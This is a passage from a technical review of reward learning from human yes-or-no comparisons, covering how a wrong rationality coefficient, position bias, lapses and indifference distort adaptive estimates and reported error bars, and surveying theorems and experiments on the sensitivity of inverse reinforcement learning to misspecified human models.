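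At k = 1 the average offer cancels out, and the estimate no longer depends on where the robot began. At k = 4, the estimate lies a quarter of the way from the average of the robot's past offers to θ. The robot offers that estimate next, which moves the average slightly, and the new estimate lies a quarter of the way from the new average to θ. Early offers weigh heavily in the average, so the estimates stay close to them. If the first few answers happen to be wrong, they also have a lasting effect, because they shift the early offers to one side and the later estimates with them.

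This feedback makes the reported variance wrong. The formula 4/(β̂²n) accounts for the noise in the answers but treats the positions of the offers as fixed, whereas under adaptive querying those positions depend on the noise in all the earlier answers. With k = 1 this makes no difference, because the positions cancel.

Feedback also helps the estimate recover from a wrong k. With k = 2, a fixed design at 4 seconds never gets beyond 4.5, while an adaptive design eventually reaches θ whatever the value of k, because its queries keep moving until yes and no are equally common. Ying and Wu (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Sequential Designs Based on Maximum Likelihood Recursions*, proved a version of this for learners that refit by maximum likelihood, including with the logistic curve. With a simple limit on the design, their recursions converge to the right query point even when the assumed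 model is wrong. So when the coefficient is wrong, adaptive querying avoids a permanent error in the estimate but gives an unreliable error bar.

When k is below 1, the robot overshoots. Its next offers fall on the far side of θ, and the answers move its estimate back, so a low β̂ adds some variance but doesn't cause anchoring. Hodges and Lehmann concluded that if the slope is uncertain, a step constant that might be too large is better than one that might be too small. For the robot, this means erring towards a low β̂. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, likewise found that assuming more noise reduced the extra error from fitting a wrong model to selected queries.

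### What happens in thirty queries

Few people will answer a thousand questions about obstacle clearance, so the error after a small number of queries matters. Hodges and Lehmann calculated the exact small-sample error of the straight-line recursion and split it into what remains of the starting error and the variance from the answers. The next table converts their values for 30 queries into root-mean-square errors in seconds, for a person with β = 1 and a first offer 1 second away from θ.

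| k | Share of the starting error that remains | Actual error (s) | Reported error (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 0.83 | under 1% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1.25 | 1% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 1.67 | 6% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 17% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 43% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

At this length, the error does not change dramatically at k = 2. The real error of a robot with k = 2.5 is only about 14% larger than that of a robot with the right coefficient. But the k = 2.5 robot reports an error of 0.15 seconds when its real error is 0.42 seconds, and at k = 5 the real error is more than seven times the reported one. Hodges and Lehmann remarked that the large-sample theory is somewhat misleading near this threshold, because the variance it treats as infinite grows slowly.

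The table applies only when the starting offer is fairly close to θ. If the robot starts far from θ, the person gives nearly the same answer every time, and each answer can move the estimate by at most 2/(β̂n) seconds, however large the error. The straight-line approximation leaves out this limit, so in it the size of each move keeps growing with the distance from θ.

*Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments* (Wu, 1983) shows how much a poor start can matter. Wu wanted to find the stimulus that produces a response half the time, which is mathematically the same as finding the wait that a person accepts half the time. Each simulated run began with ten preset trials. A logistic curve fitted to those ten gave several methods the same starting point, and each method then chose its own trials up to a total of 35.

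When the true curve was a standard logistic, the Robbins-Monro method with the theoretically best step, equivalent to k = 1, had a root-mean-square error of 1.19 after 35 trials. Steps four times as large, equivalent to k = 0.25, reduced it to 0.73. The theoretically best step did worse because the ten preset trials sometimes left the starting point far from the true value. From there, the estimate could have moved by at most about 2.4 units, even if all 24 remaining answers had shifted it in the same direction.

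Wu's own method refitted the whole logistic curve, including its slope, after every trial. Its error was about 0.35, close to the standard error of 0.34 that the large-sample formula gives for a learner with the right slope. It needed 25% to 60% fewer trials than the best competing method to reach the same accuracy, and it also did well when the true curve was normal rather than logistic. All of these results come from simulations in which the answers were drawn from a smooth, symmetric curve, without lapses or indifference.

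Part of the advantage came from the logistic curve itself. When a robot refits the full curve, a new answer at the current estimate moves it by about

(y − ½) / (β̂ Σ σ′ᵢ),

where σ′ᵢ is the steepness of the logistic curve at β̂ times the distance from the ith offer to the current estimate. The steepness is never more than ¼, so the step is at least as large as in the recursion. Early offers that now look far from a tie contribute almost nothing to the sum, which lets the robot leave a bad start faster. A Bayesian learner that keeps the full likelihood shares this feature, and so the table somewhat exaggerates anchoring in its bottom rows. Once most of the offers lie close to the estimate, the two procedures agree.

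The derivation also covers only one unknown. When there are several weights to learn, each comparison constrains one combination of them, so the robot can estimate some combinations well while still being far off on others. The ratio k/(2 − k) then indicates the direction of the problem but can't be used as a correction factor.

### Learning the slope from the same answers

The learner can estimate the slope along with θ so that k approaches 1, which works in theory. According to Lai and Yuan, Lai and Robbins showed in a 1981 sequel that if the least-squares slope estimate is kept within suitable bounds, the estimate of θ is as accurate in the long run as if the slope were known. Wu showed that a straight-line version of his method is equivalent to theirs. Without these bounds, if the learner refits both the slope and the intercept after every answer, there is a positive probability that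 the slope estimate never converges to the true value.

However, queries near a tie carry very little information about the slope. For a learner with the right coefficient, the squared distances between its offers and θ add up to only about (4/β²) log n. For the robot with β = 1, the total after a thousand offers is about 28 seconds squared, the same as for seven offers placed 2 seconds from the tie. Yu and colleagues report that the relative error of the slope estimate therefore shrinks as 1/√(log n). It is 54% after 30 queries, 38% after a thousand and 27% after a million. The standard error that the learner reports for θ has the same relative error.

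A robot that wants to know β has to ask some questions it would otherwise consider wasteful.

### Other departures as a change of slope

If a person is equally likely to say yes or no at a true tie, their behaviour near ties affects the recursion only through the slope of their probability of saying yes at that point. The effective k is the robot's assumed slope, β̂/4, divided by the person's actual slope. The table applies this to departures from the logistic rule, with a nominal β̂ of 1. The indifferent person in the table is the gradual kind and guesses yes or no with equal probability.

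| How the person answers | Slope at the tie | Effective k | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rationality, β = 1/3 | 0.083 | 3 | error shrinks as n^(−1/3) |
| Normal curve (unit probit) | 0.399 | 0.63 | actual variance 0.46 times reported |
| Lapses in 10% of answers | 0.225 | 1.11 | actual variance 1.25 times reported |
| Gradual indifference, δ = 1 s | 0.197 | 1.27 | actual variance 1.7 times reported |
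| Noise that grows with D, ten-centimetre offers | 0.025 (per second of d) | 10 | error shrinks as n^(−1/10) |

Lapses have a small effect by this measure, though they can do much more damage through the easy questions asked early on. Gradual indifference has a serious effect when the indifference zone is wide. With β̂ = β, the effective k exceeds 2 when βδ is above about 1.76, and above that value the reported error shrinks faster than the real error.

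In the last row, which is the worst case, the effective k is 10. Asking a hundred times as many questions would reduce the robot's error by a factor of only 1.6, but the robot would report a tenfold reduction.

### Position bias moves the target

The recursion stops drifting only where the person is equally likely to accept or decline, so with a position bias of b the estimate converges to

θ + b/β.

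For the person with θ = 5, β = 1 and b = 0.4, the estimate converges to 5.4 seconds. The assumed β̂ affects how fast the estimate converges but not the value it reaches. The person's true β does affect that value, because the same lean moves a less rational person's switching point further. With β = 1/3, the estimate would converge to 6.2 seconds.

The answers do not reveal this bias. Even with the correct β̂ = 1, the robot's reported standard error is 0.4 after 25 queries, as large as the bias, and the 95% interval contains the true θ about 83% of the time. Further queries narrow the interval around the wrong value, so it contains the true θ 48% of the time after 100 queries and 2% after 400.

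Larger contrasts would reduce the displacement if the noise stayed constant. When the options differ by ten centimetres, a lean of 0.4 produces a displacement of only 0.04 seconds per centimetre. If the noise grows in proportion to the total difference, as in the phone-plan experiments, the displacement returns to 0.4.

### Indifference freezes the estimate

For one-centimetre offers, the person with an indifference zone of δ = 1 second flips a coin between 4 and 6 seconds. When the estimate is outside this range, the answers push it back in. Inside the range, they favour neither direction, and the recursion adds up random steps of 2/(β̂n) seconds.

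These steps shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise converges, as Lai and Yuan explain. In the usual setting, this lets the response curve bring the estimate to the right answer. In the indifference zone the curve is flat, so the estimate converges to a point set by the coin flips, which may be anywhere between 4 and 6 or at one of the edges. If it were equally likely to stop anywhere in the zone, its root-mean-square error would be 0.58 seconds, and further one-centimetre offers would not reduce it.

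Meanwhile the reported uncertainty goes to zero. With β̂ = 1, the robot might stand at 5.6 seconds after 100 answers and report a standard error of 0.2. After 10,000 it would report 0.02. These figures do describe something. The variance of all the steps still to come is about

(4/β̂²)(1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + …) ≈ 4/(β̂²n),

which is the variance the robot reports. It has a good idea of where its own estimate will end up, and no idea where in the zone θ is.

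An error inside the zone is harmless for one-centimetre trades, because the person does not care about differences that small. But the robot will also use θ for larger trades, where the same error can produce a reward difference outside the zone. If it has settled on 5.8 seconds per centimetre, it will take a detour of 57 seconds to gain ten centimetres of clearance, when the person would accept at most 50 and would notice the extra 7. Ten-centimetre offers would have narrowed θ down to within 0.1 of its true value, provided the zone stayed the same width for larger options.

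People who give a default answer when indifferent, instead of answering at random, cause different errors. If they always say yes, the robot raises its offers until it leaves the zone of indifference, and it converges to the zone's upper edge at 6 seconds.

A person who repeats their previous answer when indifferent can keep the estimate from converging. A run of yeses raises it to 6 seconds, where the person eventually says no, and a run of noes then lowers it to 4. Because the steps shrink as 2/(β̂n), crossing the zone multiplies the query count by about e^(β̂δ), or 2.7 with β̂ = 1. An estimate at 4 seconds after query 10 would reach 6 around query 27, return to 4 around query 74 and reach 6 again around query 200, when the robot would report a standard error of 0.14 seconds.

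A real choice curve may be very flat at the tie without being completely flat. Yu and colleagues list convergence rates for curves that move away from the halfway point like |x − θ|^γ near the tie at θ, where γ = 1 is an ordinary slope and larger values are flatter. For γ = 3, the Robbins-Monro error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so increasing the number of queries from 10 to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of about 1.7. The best rate any method can guarantee for such a curve is n^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors, which would reduce the error by a factor of about 2.2 over the same range. Much of the slowness therefore comes from the person's answers, and a better procedure would not remove it.

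Yu and colleagues propose an alternative that does not assume a slope. It starts with an interval that contains the tie, repeats the question at the midpoint until a sequential test shows with confidence whether yes or no is the more common answer, and then discards half of the interval. For the indifferent person who flips a coin, the test would probably never finish once the midpoint fell inside the zone. The interval would stop shrinking, and its width would accurately reflect how closely the answers had located the tie. The drawback is that the method asks a person the same question many times and assumes that each reply is independent of the last. Position bias would also cause errors in this method, because it too locates the tie at the wait where yes and no are equally common.

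## How far a wrong model of the person can move the learned reward

With a position bias of 0.4, the household robot's estimate of θ settled at 5.4 seconds instead of the true 5. It settled at 4.5 when offers were fixed at 4 seconds and the assumed rationality coefficient was twice the true value. Each estimate is a *best-fitting reward*, the reward that a misspecified model converges to with unlimited answers. Statisticians know a good deal about where this reward lies, but researchers who study learning from demonstrations disagree about how far it can be from the truth.

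### The best-fitting reward depends on the questions

Suppose the person says yes to a question with probability p and the model predicts a yes with probability q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch, in natural units called nats:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence between the person's actual answer probabilities, p, and those a candidate reward predicts, q, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. As answers accumulate, the average log-likelihood of any candidate reward approaches a constant minus its average divergence over the questions asked. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the reward with the smallest average divergence, and so does a Bayesian posterior unless the prior excludes that reward. If the noise model is correct, the true reward has an average divergence of zero, so no choice of questions can make another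 reward fit better. If the noise model is wrong, the reward that fits best depends on which questions are asked.

Suppose the robot uses only two offers with the person who has θ = 5 and β = 1 and answers at random 10% of the time. The robot's model has no lapse term, but it fits both the slope b and the value t in P(yes) = σ(b(t − x)). With two unknowns, it can match the rate of yeses at both offers exactly.

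| Offers for one centimetre | Midpoint of the offers | Rates of yeses | Fitted slope b | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s and 7 s | 5 s | 84%, 16% | 0.84 | 5.0 |
| 1 s and 7 s | 4 s | 93%, 16% | 0.72 | 4.7 |
| 3 s and 11 s | 7 s | 84%, 5% | 0.57 | 5.9 |

The person is the same in every row and the average divergence is always zero, so one cannot detect the error from the quality of the fit. The fitted value lies between the true θ and the midpoint of the offers.

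### When a wrong curve still gives the right direction

Paul Ruud proved in 1983 that, in discrete choice models, a learner with the wrong link function can still recover the direction of the reward, meaning the ratios between its weights. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to a wide class of fitting methods. The direction is enough to determine θ, which is the weight on clearance divided by the size of the weight on delay.

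Here x is the difference in features between the two options, and w* is the vector of true weights. The result needs three conditions. The answer must depend on x only through the reward difference d = w*·x. The learner must be free to choose the overall scale of its weights. The distribution of x must be centred on zero and elliptical, meaning that its contours of equal density are ellipses, as in a normal distribution.

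The proof compares questions with the same true difference d. Among these questions, the difference w·x predicted by any candidate weights w varies, but for an elliptical distribution it averages c·d, with the same constant c for every d. The answers depend only on d, so they are unrelated to the variation around c·d. Because logistic loss is convex, this variation cannot improve the average fit. The weights c·w* therefore fit at least as well as w, and the best fit must be a multiple of w*. The multiple is positive if the person says yes more often when d is higher.

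The argument does not depend on the shape of the person's choice curve, so it holds for a normal curve, lapses, indifference with a coin flip and even position bias, since a lean towards the first option cancels when the questions are balanced around zero. It does not hold when noise grows with the dissimilarity D, because two questions with the same d can then have different error rates. It also fails for a person who repeats the previous answer.

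One-centimetre offers violate the condition on x because the clearance difference never varies, and the table shows the consequence. Active querying violates it more generally, because the learner replaces a balanced set of questions with a selected set centred on its current estimate, which reflects errors in earlier answers. If the robot's estimate of θ is wrongly 7 and it asks about offers of 3 and 11 seconds, the best fit is 5.9, which is shifted towards 7. If it then discards those answers and asks about offers 4 seconds either side of 5.9, the best fit moves to 5.5. Recentring gradually corrects the error, as in the adaptive recursion, but some of the original error remains after any finite set of questions.

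### A small model error can have a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small error in the model of the person guarantees a small error in the learned reward. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of someone acting in a series of situations. In this setting, the noise model takes a reward and gives a *policy*, the probability of each action in each situation.

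Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any assumed model, any data set of continuous actions and any tolerance ε, there is a human policy that stays within a KL divergence of ε from the assumed one in every situation and for every reward. If the person follows that policy, the reward parameters estimated by maximum likelihood have a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

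The construction adds a narrow spike of probability at each action in the data set, but only under the true reward. Narrow enough spikes contain almost no probability, so the divergence is tiny. But the data fall on the spikes, and a learner whose model omits them infers a different reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, because the spikes have to match the data.

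This construction does not work for yes-or-no answers. A spike can raise the density at one exact steering angle a billionfold while adding almost nothing to the divergence. But a yes has an ordinary probability, which must be close to the model's prediction if the divergence is small. The learned reward can still be far off if the answers barely depend on the reward.

### A bound, and what it says about comparisons

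The second theorem of Hong and colleagues is the reassuring one. If the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c in every direction, a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence is between the person's policy and the assumed policy at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person visits.

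The last step of the printed proof has a gap. It discards a term as though it were a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. But the term averages over actions taken under the true reward while comparing probabilities under the inferred one, so it can be negative. With unlimited data a simpler argument gives the same bound. Let K(w) be the average divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions at w. The fitted reward ŵ minimises K, so curvature of at least c gives

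(c/2)‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ K(w*) − K(ŵ) ≤ K(w*).

Pairwise choices do not satisfy the condition as stated. For a comparison with feature difference x, the log-probability of an answer has curvature β̂²σ(1 − σ) along x and zero curvature perpendicular to x. With two or more free weights, c is therefore zero for each individual comparison, and the bound is infinite.

The simpler argument fixes this because it requires curvature only in the average over all the questions. If the questions jointly test every combination of weights, the average curvature is positive in every direction, and its smallest value can replace c. This value is close to zero if the questions hardly test some combination of weights.

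Even with one unknown, the bound on the error depends heavily on where one measures the curvature. For the robot with β̂ = 2 whose offers are all at 4 seconds, if θ could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the smallest curvature is 0.000025 and the bound is 82 seconds. The curvature between the true and fitted values is at least 0.42, which gives a bound of 0.63 seconds, against an actual error of 0.5. The next table shows the second calculation for other cases. The true values are θ = 5 and β = 1, and β̂ is 1 except in the first row.

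| Departure and offers | Average KL at the true θ (nats) | Smallest curvature | Bound on the error (s) | Actual error (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β̂ = 2, offers at 4 s | 0.083 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Position bias of 0.4, offers at 5.4 s | 0.020 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Lapses in 10% of answers, offers at 4 s | 0.0013 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Lapses in 10% of answers, offers at 11 s | 0.111 | 0.0025 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

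The last two rows describe the same person. Moving the offers from 4 to 11 seconds makes the divergence about 80 times larger and the curvature about 80 times smaller, so the error grows from a tenth of a second to three seconds. Near ties therefore limit the harm from lapses, but not from position bias, which has an error of 0.4 seconds even with a divergence of only 0.02 nats.

The bound on the squared error of the learned reward is linear in the divergence, so the error itself may shrink only as the square root of the divergence. If a better model of the person cuts the divergence by a factor of 100, the bound on the error falls by a factor of 10.

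### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether errors in the learned reward stay small when the demonstrator has plausible biases. In three simulated grids of 8 by 4 cells, a demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The learner assumed the demonstrator was noisily optimal and had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others undervalued later rewards.

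They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 32 candidates. Each inference used 10,000 observations, and they repeated it over ten data sets. The simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were only partly trained. To study real human behaviour, they collected play from ten people, trained one policy to imitate all of it, and moved the learner's model of the player in steps from near-optimal play to that policy. The ten people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad.

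In all of these tests, smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors, and no small divergence produced a disastrous reward. This is decent evidence that ordinary biases do not cause the adversarial spikes. The evidence is weaker for comparisons with several weights, because every experiment inferred a single number and so could not leave any direction poorly tested. The human test was also an easy one, because the learner's model moved straight towards the imitated policy and was bound to end up correct. A real attempt to improve a model might fix one bias and leave another.

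The paper also derives bounds for particular biases, but they are too loose to be very useful. One bound covers errors in the *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later relative to one now. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, this bound allows a divergence of 500 nats. By comparison, the divergence is only 1.6 nats when a person who always chooses the same one of five actions is modelled as choosing uniformly at random.

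### The case for high sensitivity

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) reach a much less hopeful conclusion about the same problem. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. To calculate it, they strip each reward of the parts that never affect the ranking, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings.

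By this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee any accuracy under small perturbations of the observed policy. Comparisons show why. Suppose that for one person the first option is better by βd = 0.02, and for another it is worse by the same amount. The first person chooses it 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate can therefore make one person look like the other, whose reward is the exact opposite.

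Skalse and Abate also show that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the learned reward badly wrong. Suppose a reward adds a bonus when the person enters a place and subtracts it when they leave. If the subtraction is adjusted for the person's discount factor, the two cancel and the person's behaviour does not change. Under a slightly different discount factor, a small fraction of the bonus is left over, and since the bonus can be any size, this remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward. With such an error, there is no guarantee that the learned reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between the two scaled rewards. An error in the assumed effects of actions causes the same problem.

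In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a learner using the Boltzmann model recovers the exact ranking of policies even if it assumes the wrong rationality coefficient β, because a wrong β only rescales the reward. They also proved that any other error in the model of the person can change the ranking. If the learner needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann model still works for any person who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

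Lapses meet that weaker condition, but the lapsing person in the first table still led the robot to a θ of 5.9. The theorem applies to a learner that sees the exact choice probabilities in every situation and has a reward flexible enough to match them. Such a learner could value each offer separately, and would correctly rate the 4-second offer as worth taking and the 6-second offer as not. The robot saw only two offers and drew a straight line between them. Position bias violates even the weaker condition, because the person accepts offers between 5 and 5.4 seconds more often than not and would be better off declining them.

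### Where the two analyses part

The theorems are compatible, partly because they measure the distance between rewards differently. Two people who choose the first option 50.5% and 49.5% of the time have nearly identical reward parameters, so Hong and colleagues would count confusing them as a negligible error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one. If the person really is nearly indifferent, the error matters little and Hong and colleagues' measure seems better. But answers close to 50–50 can also come from someone with a low β who cares a great deal about the choice, and for that person a reward with the wrong sign is a serious error.

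The second difference is that the positive theorem concerns one true reward and averages over the situations the person actually visits, whereas the negative theorems consider the worst case and need only one pair of rewards, anywhere in the permitted set, that the learner could confuse. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set may remove some of their counterexamples, and describe a probabilistic version that requires accuracy only on a set of likely rewards. A reward built from a few features, such as clearance and delay, usually cannot include a bonus that cancels itself, and a choice between two fully displayed options does not require the learner to predict the effects of actions. The discount result is therefore a weaker threat to comparisons than to demonstrations.

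The analyses also differ in their assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assume that one reward fits the data uniquely and that the likelihood is strongly log-concave, meaning it curves sharply in every direction. This excludes the flat regions where the counterexamples lie. Skalse and Abate object in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that most real problems have no unique best reward and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition left mostly unexamined. That is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues do give a counterexample, a grid in which moving up is the best action for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for middling ones. But the criticism is fair for comparisons, because no single comparison meets the condition once there are two weights to learn. Skalse and Abate note that their results mostly concern unlimited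 data and that empirical study of misspecification would be valuable.

For a learner that asks questions, the bound based on average curvature is more useful, because its terms can be estimated for a given set of questions and a suspected departure from the assumed model of the person. Neither group studied such learners. Their learners watch demonstrations and do not choose which situations arise, whereas an active learner's questions determine both the average divergence and the curvature.

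### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much less accurately a learner infers rewards when it assumes Boltzmann choice for people with systematic biases. They simulated demonstrators with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead, overrating their control over chance events, or expecting good luck. The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. They scored the learner by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that its posterior gives to the true reward. A learner that ignores the data and keeps a uniform prior scores ln 64, about 4.16.

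A learner that assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 did far worse than one with the correct model, and could do worse than the prior. It misread the person's behaviour and became overconfident, moving its belief away from the true reward. In one example, a grid has a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. A demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the near reward and goes there. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the near reward is almost as large as the far one.

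Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann choice. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. The demonstrators were all simulated, and each had a single bias, so it is unknown how much a wrong model would harm reward learning from real people.

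They also found that errors can carry information. Suppose the first option is better than the second by 1, 2 or 3 units. A perfectly rational person picks it every time, so the choices do not reveal how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, and a learner that knows β can infer the size of the difference from the rate. A learner that assumes β̂ = 2 would infer differences of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the same rates, so it would rank the options correctly but halve every difference.

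## What experiments with wrong noise models have found

If only its rationality coefficient is wrong, the household robot still finds the right θ eventually by asking adaptive questions, although its error bar is wrong along the way. Experiments have tested cases that this calculation leaves out, including rewards with several weights, preference functions of the wrong form and real annotators. Several also include a learner that picks questions at random. When a model is misspecified, the reward that fits best depends on which questions were asked. Random questions usually resemble the situations in which a system will later use the reward, but adaptive questions may not.

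### Adaptive questions and a wrong preference function

Sloman and colleagues measured *active learning bias* as the proportion by which a learner's loss after adaptive querying exceeds the loss of the best-fitting parameter value. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a new observation, averaged over the situations the learner will eventually have to predict.

In the first test, the learner observed a number y, rather than a choice, at an input x between 0 and 100. The true relationship was quadratic, and the noise was normal with a standard deviation of 100. The learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic to 100 observations. Over 1,000 simulated experiments, adaptive querying reduced the loss faster than random querying for the quadratic and the cubic, which can both represent the true relationship, but the two methods ended with the same loss.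 For the straight line, adaptive querying ended with a higher loss than random querying.

This test isolates the harm done by an unrepresentative set of questions. In a regression with normal noise of fixed size, the most informative input depends on the earlier inputs but not on the values observed there. The learner could therefore choose all 100 questions before starting, whereas the robot's later questions depend on the answers it gets. When the model is a straight line, the most informative input is always at one end of the range. If half of the observations fall at each end, the fitted line meets the parabola at both ends and misses it in between. Its mean squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best line.

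The second test used choices. Simulated people accepted or declined 200 random gambles, each with a probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise losing an amount L. The learner assumed expected utility theory in a simple form with one unknown, α:

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α, with P(accept) = σ(βV).

The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992 as a better description of how people choose. It multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor Λ and replaces each probability with a decision weight w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which exaggerates small chances:

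V = w(p)G^α − w(1 − p)ΛL^α.

Each simulated person had an α and a γ between 0 and 1 and a Λ between 1 and 2. For one such person, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.5, Λ = 1.5 and β = 1, the table shows the α that an expected-utility learner would infer from unlimited answers to a single gamble.

| Gamble | How often the person accepts | Best-fitting α |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $20, otherwise lose $10 | 47% | 0 |
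| 90% chance of $10, otherwise lose $10 | 78% | 0.19 |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise lose $10 | 99.8% | 0.43 |

Each gamble gives a different estimate of α, and none gives the true value of 0.5. An adaptive learner asks about the gambles that would best reveal α if expected utility theory were right, and the α that fits those gambles may fit the rest of the 200 badly.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random querying both came close to the true model's loss, and adaptive querying did so faster. When they followed prospect theory, 100 adaptive questions gave a higher average loss over all 200 gambles than 100 random ones. The excess loss generally grew with the divergence between the people's choices and the fitted model, although the relationship was looser than in the regression.

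In this comparison, the preference function was wrong but the noise model was right, with β = 1 for both the people and the learner. The result shows that adaptive querying can do worse than random querying when the model is misspecified, but not that a wrong β is enough to cause this.

### Why assuming more noise helped

In the regression, Sloman and colleagues then raised the learner's assumed noise from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000, while the true value stayed at 100. Active learning bias disappeared, both for a line fitted to a quadratic and for a quadratic fitted to a cubic. A learner that assumes more noise makes broader predictions and also asks slightly different questions, and either could have removed the bias. To separate these effects, they kept the questions selected under the smaller assumed noise but fitted the observations under the larger one. The bias fell by almost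 the same amount, so the broader predictions accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Assuming more noise reduces the penalty for a wrong curve without necessarily improving the curve. Under normal noise, an error e adds e²/(2s²) to the loss, where s is the assumed standard deviation, so making s ten times larger divides this part of the loss by 100. In these simulations, the largest divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model fell from 4.44 nats to 1.85. Of those 1.85 nats, 1.81 come from the exaggerated noise and only 0.04 from the wrong curve, according to the formula for the divergence between two normal distributions. The best-fitting curve is the same under both noise assumptions.

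The learner that assumes more noise is therefore less overconfident, but apart from the effect of its prior, its estimate may be just as wrong. Being less overconfident helps a system that takes its uncertainty into account, for instance by avoiding a decision that the data barely support, but it would help little if the system simply acts on its best estimate. When the original model is already nearly right, as in simulations where the divergence was below 1.81 nats, assuming a standard deviation of 1,000 would make the overall fit worse.

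For the gambles, Sloman and colleagues set β̂ to 0.1 when the true β was 1, an overestimation ratio k of 0.1, and active learning bias again shrank. They did not try a k above 1. They also fixed β̂ in advance rather than having the learner estimate it. A learner that estimated β̂ would probably lower it, because it would mistake choices that its preference function cannot explain for noise.

In another test with yes-or-no answers, the learner assumed that the log-odds of a yes were linear in x when they were actually quadratic. Adaptive querying did worse than random querying at all three assumed noise levels, and assuming more noise reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The learner assumes more noise by using a lower coefficient, but it can offset this with larger weights, so the coefficient matters here only because the prior discourages large weights. Lowering the coefficient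 amounts to a stronger prior belief that the choice curve is shallow.

### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied the rationality coefficient directly in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated people wanted a marker to cross a 10-by-10 grid of coloured cells, where each of four colours had a different reward. The learner considered 1,000 possible sets of rewards and learned from comparisons between two paths, demonstrations of a good path, or emergency stops, in which the person halts the marker partway.

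One learner used a default β̂ of 1. Another fitted β̂ to 20 answers about rewards it already knew, and a third used the true β. Each then received five answers about an unknown reward. The questions in this part of the study were random, so β̂ affected only how each learner interpreted the answers.

Ghosal and colleagues scored each learner by *regret*, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the marker misses when it follows the learned reward. The fitted β̂ was accurate to within about 0.06 on average, and the learner that used it had regret close to that of the learner with the true β. The default learner did much worse when the person was very noisy (k well above 1), but lost little when the person was more rational than the default (k below 1).

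Underestimation increased the squared error of the reward weights, even where the regret stayed low. One reason, which Ghosal and colleagues point out, is that adding a constant to every reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that they represented each candidate reward by a vector of length 1 and used the average of the learner's belief as its estimate. The average of widely scattered vectors is shorter than 1, so an uncertain learner's estimate can point in the right direction and still have a large squared error.

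### Three propositions about the asymmetry

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimation does more harm. The first is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂. Under their model, the likelihood of a choice c is

exp(β̂r(c)) / Σ exp(β̂r(c′)),

where the sum covers all the options the person could have chosen. The printed proof keeps the numerator and drops the sum. That is not valid, because the sum changes with the reward. The proof also assumes that if an option is the best one under the true reward, then no other reward values that option more highly, which does not follow.

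The household robot provides a counterexample. A perfectly rational person with θ = 5 accepts waits of 2 and 4 seconds for one centimetre and declines a wait of 6. The most likely θ is 5.0 with β̂ = 3, 5.1 with β̂ = 1, and about 11 with β̂ = 0.1. A learner that underestimates rationality predicts close to even odds of acceptance for every offer unless θ is extreme, so it fits an extreme θ to account for two acceptances out of three.

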